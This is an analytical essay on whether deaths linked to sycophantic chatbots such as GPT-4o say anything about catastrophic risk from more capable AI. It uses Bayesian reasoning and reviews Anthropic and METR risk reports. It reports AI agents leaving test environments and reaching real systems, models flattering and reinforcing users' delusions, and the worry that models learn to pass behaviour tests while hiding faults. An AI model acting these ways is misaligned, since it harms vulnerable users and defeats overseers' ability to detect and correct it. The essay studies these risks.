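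The calculation also assumes that the systems stay the same, but companies replace them every few months with more capable ones. Most of the feared catastrophes require abilities that the models of 2023 did not have. If models had been able to give real help with a biological weapon for only the past six months, the relevant record would be half a year long, with a ceiling of six catastrophes a year. If no model could yet do it, there would be no ceiling at all, because the record would contain no evidence about what happens once models can.

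The same applies to defending the record by pointing to how helpful chatbots usually are. Billions of good conversations are strong evidence that the next ordinary conversation will go well, but weak evidence about how chatbots will behave in rare conditions that none of them included.

### What the deaths change

The chatbot harms bear most directly on the claim that chatbots have seriously harmed nobody, which is false if a chatbot contributed to even one death. The quoted messages make that more likely than not in Adam Raine's case. In 2026 companies also disclosed that AI agents, models that act on computers by themselves, had left test environments and reached real outside systems. The president of the evaluation group METR described this pattern in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Whether AI has a good safety record therefore no longer depends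 on chatbots alone.

Whether the deaths should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is a separate question. In probability theory, evidence supports a hypothesis only if we would expect to see that evidence more often when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of it if the hypothesis is false)

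The hypothesis here is that a much more capable system, built with present methods, will one day cause a catastrophe. The evidence is that a widely used chatbot reinforced its users' despair and delusions for months, against its maker's own rules. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose someone initially gives the hypothesis a 10% chance of being true. If chatbot harms and catastrophes have separate causes, the harms are equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, say 60%. Learning of the harms therefore leaves the estimate at 10%, however terrible the deaths are.

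Suppose the two share a cause, such as a training method that produces unwanted behaviour or tests that miss it. A person might then expect the chatbot harms with 90% probability if the hypothesis is true and 45% if it is false. Seeing the harms would double the odds to 2 to 9, which raises the estimate to about 18%. Someone who gives a shared cause a 50% chance would arrive at about 14%.

If a shared cause makes these harms evidence about more capable systems, it makes later improvements evidence too, which people who cite the deaths as a warning tend to overlook. Newer OpenAI models respond much better to users with delusions than GPT-4o did. Suppose such an improvement has a 50% chance if the hypothesis is true and an 80% chance if it is false. The odds then fall to 1.25 to 9, which brings the estimate back down to about 12%.

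| Belief about the causes | After learning of the harms | After also learning of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot harms and catastrophes have separate causes | 10% | 10% |
| They share a cause, and the improvement is a good sign | 18% | 12% |
| They share a cause, but companies would manage such an improvement either way | 18% | 18% |

The number of deaths matters less for predicting how more capable systems will behave than for judging how dangerous chatbots are. Twelve of the sixteen publicly reported deaths involve ChatGPT, and several of those involve one model, GPT-4o. Once a few transcripts have shown how that model behaved, further cases involving it add little evidence about the next generation. A death after the repairs would add more evidence. If the full record showed that ChatGPT introduced the idea of suicide to Mathias Habib in 2026, the improvement would look less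 complete, and the estimate in the second row should move back towards 18%.

### Training that rewards a stand-in

Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argue that the shared cause is training, which leaves a model with "brittle proxies", rough stand-ins for what its developers wanted. The model can get better at programming or chemistry while its aims remain just as loosely connected to what people want. On this account, the process that produced a flattering chatbot will also produce a powerful system with the wrong aims.

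They point out that OpenAI stated plainly what it wanted. On 25 April 2025, ChatGPT's standing instructions were to match the user's "vibe". By 28 April they were to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A person given that instruction would know what to do, yet users could still get flattery from ChatGPT in August. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that month, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. This was a large reduction, but the behaviour remained after more than three months of effort and public embarrassment.

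Yudkowsky and Soares expect more repairs of this sort, each removing one visible fault while others appear. They also expect that models will eventually be capable enough to fake the behaviour that engineers look for. Cotra (2026) raises a related worry about present systems in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies publish models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on the tests.

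A good objection to this argument is that the April 2025 update, with its reward for thumbs-up ratings, looks more like the result of a company rewarding the wrong thing than of strange drives. A call centre makes the same mistake when it rewards staff for short calls and finds them hanging up on customers. If so, a better measure may solve the problem. But the fault would still carry over to more capable systems wherever companies reward something easy to measure instead of what they want, and the more complicated the task, the harder it is to measure well.

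Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that current models don't seem to have a strategy. They note that when ChatGPT had a hedge fund manager under its influence, it did not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more. Scenarios in which people lose control of AI usually involve a system that persistently pursues an aim across many situations and against resistance. ChatGPT did almost the opposite by giving way to users. The more plausible danger from an overly agreeable model is that it would help someone commit a crime.

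They treat the harms as evidence for their view but the repairs as something they expected anyway (the last row of the table above), so the repairs don't count against it. This position is coherent, since training can hide a fault without removing it. But anyone who holds it can learn little from any model's good behaviour, and has to base the case for catastrophe on theory and failures alone.

Anthropic's account of its own agents gives some support, at a general level, to the idea of a common cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes incidents in which the company's models entered real computer systems to a failure of operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A chatbot that pleases a deluded user at the user's expense can be described in similar terms, as a model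 that pursues what training rewarded and disregards the damage. But the chatbot was rewarded for approval and the agents presumably for completing tasks, so removing thumbs-up ratings from training would not fix the agents' behavior. The operational security failure, in which someone wrongly connected an evaluation environment to the internet, has no counterpart in the chatbot deaths.

### Companions as misaligned systems

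In June 2025, Goedecke thought the main AI companies had strong reasons to release safe models and had so far succeeded. He was more worried about companion chatbots, which he called "already misaligned". On sites such as Character.AI, users write characters and push them to behave as lovers or fictional villains. He described such sites as crowdsourced attempts to misalign AI models. If users have almost unlimited control over a chatbot, some of the characters will eventually encourage self-harm.

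On this view, the harm comes from people who deliberately shape a model into something its original developer would not have released. Goedecke thinks the same habit could become much more dangerous once models control machines. He predicts that someone will install a companion character in the first general-purpose robot within about a week of its going on sale. If the leading companies' models refuse to play the part, the owner can use an open model, which is almost as good and can be retrained by anyone. He can imagine such a robot killing people, although he offers this only as one possible future.

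The argument describes how today's harms could lead to worse ones without relying on any theory of models' goals. The open models in the tests by Aquilina and colleagues confirmed delusions far more often than the leading companies' newest models, but the argument fits most of the known deaths poorly. Three quarters of them involve ChatGPT, a general chatbot from the best-known company in the field, and Adam Raine did not write a character for it to play. Goedecke also wrote that he knew of no violence connected with OpenAI's sycophantic update. Less than two months later, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother after ChatGPT had apparently supported his suspicions of her for months.

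Goedecke's best guess is that the first AI disaster will come not from conversation but from an agent that a government or company connects to a system for collecting debts, approving medical care or managing tenancies. An agent can act without a person, whereas a chatbot needs someone to carry out what it suggests. He thinks models are too weak at persuasion to turn anyone into a mass murderer, and that people would blame a bad policy written with AI on the government that adopted it.

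### Tests that miss the fault

The case for a shared weakness in testing is better documented than the case for a shared weakness in models' aims. Some of the evidence comes from an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that more capable systems will cause a catastrophe. They describe how Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved wildly in long conversations in early 2023. Its developers evidently had not expected anyone to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. Sydney's failure was front-page news, yet more than two years later OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could also weaken over a long conversation.

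Narayanan and Kapoor's other example is a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. The company had tested the tool in conditions that would not exist when people needed it.

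OpenAI's approval process had a similar gap in April 2025, when it included no test for sycophancy. Each of these failures was discovered because the public encountered it. For a chatbot, this can be an acceptable way to find faults if the company responds quickly and the harm in the meantime is small, and Altman's case for learning through release depends on it. It cannot work for a fault that causes a catastrophe the first time it appears. The same weakness in testing is therefore much more dangerous in a more capable system.

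Some evidence suggests that detection can also fail after the event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for incidents, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one from January 2026. Staff came across it in August while collecting material for an outside reviewer. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. No chatbot company has published as thorough a search for deaths among its users. Anthropic's search was easier to do, because its own files contained a record of the harm.

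The way a company makes decisions can carry over to more capable systems, whatever the technical cause of a fault. The company whose managers released the April update despite their testers' doubts will also make decisions about models with far more dangerous abilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used "record" in this sense in October 2026 when he answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, in an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological misuse and its support for California's SB 53, and wrote, "I'm proud of our track record and stand by it." Calvin's grievances included Anthropic's decision to drop a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

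A company's past choices are a better guide to the future than the number of years without a disaster, because people and incentives change more slowly than models do. Those choices can be bad even if no one has died. OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-4o available for months after describing its faults is therefore evidence about the company, while the number of deaths in those months is mostly evidence about the product.

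### Why the harms may not carry over

The main argument against a shared cause is that the chatbot harms and a catastrophe require different things. A chatbot can deepen someone's despair with only fluent replies, plenty of time and a vulnerable user. A catastrophe, as California's law defines it, requires expert-level help with a weapon, an escape from human control or an unsupervised attack. Flattering users does not make a model better at virology. A company can also build separate barriers for each danger, and the biological filters that Amodei mentioned work regardless of how warmly a model talks to lonely people.

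The barriers are less separate than this suggests if people get past them in the same way. Models often yield to a persistent user, and someone who wants dangerous information can be persistent too. Researchers could test for a shared cause by ranking models on how easily they yield to a delusional user, how easily they yield to a would-be attacker, and how often they break rules when they work as agents. If the rankings matched, even among models of similar ability, a shared cause would become much more credible. Otherwise, the deaths would be poor evidence about anything except chatbots.

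Another argument against treating these harms as a warning about more capable systems is that developers found the conversational fault and reduced it. By the reasoning in the table above, this matters only to people who think current harms and future ones share a cause, and it should reassure them. They may still doubt how much of that success would carry over to more capable systems. Thousands of users complained about flattery, and testers could reproduce it with a single message. A fault that appears only when a model has an unusual opportunity to do harm would not prompt complaints or be easy to test for.

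Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that institutions adopt new methods slowly when mistakes have serious consequences, partly because regulators require caution. They once compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them learn by crashing. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Consumer chatbots faced almost none of these restraints, so judging by their failures may lead people to overestimate what will go wrong in power stations and hospitals.

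The history of other technologies supports this argument, but the chatbot cases expose a gap in it. Millions of people began using ChatGPT as a counsellor, though no health authority had approved it for that role and no company had to decide to use it that way. A product that looked low-stakes became high-stakes without going through any of the checks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They also hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than while companies develop it, but the agents that reached outside systems in 2026 did so during tests.

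### Low risk because of limited abilities

The most direct evidence on whether past safety carries forward is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argues in detail that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims that experience with earlier models, which the company had studied closely, makes a hidden, severe and general fault unlikely in the current ones. It also claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly. Among the limitations, it lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they did, experience with earlier models would be a misleading guide to newer ones.

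METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July 2026. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

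METR's review was fairly brief and based on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access to staff and data that the company has since given METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

If METR is right, the reason for the good record matters a great deal. Low risk that results from good training or strong safeguards might last as models improve, so long as the company keeps up the work. If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, it will stay low only until they gain those abilities, which Anthropic and its competitors are spending vast sums to develop. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also based its verdict of low risk on limited abilities, along with experience of previous models. By November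 2026 the margin of safety seemed to be narrowing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Cotra thinks the science of measuring such risks has barely begun. There are no settled methods for testing whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and she thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A statistical ceiling based on the past four years would not provide that limit, because the dispute is about future systems.

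METR's finding concerns Anthropic's models, while most of the reported deaths involve OpenAI's, so neither body of evidence confirms the other. Both are compatible with the explanation that GPT-4o's training and safeguards failed some of its users badly, but the harm was limited to what a program could do by talking to one person at a time. An agent with the same weaknesses and access to money, laboratories or computer networks would not have that limit. How likely such an agent is depends on whether companies fix the weaknesses before granting the access. The chatbot cases are evidence of how companies behave when a product is popular and its fixes are incomplete.
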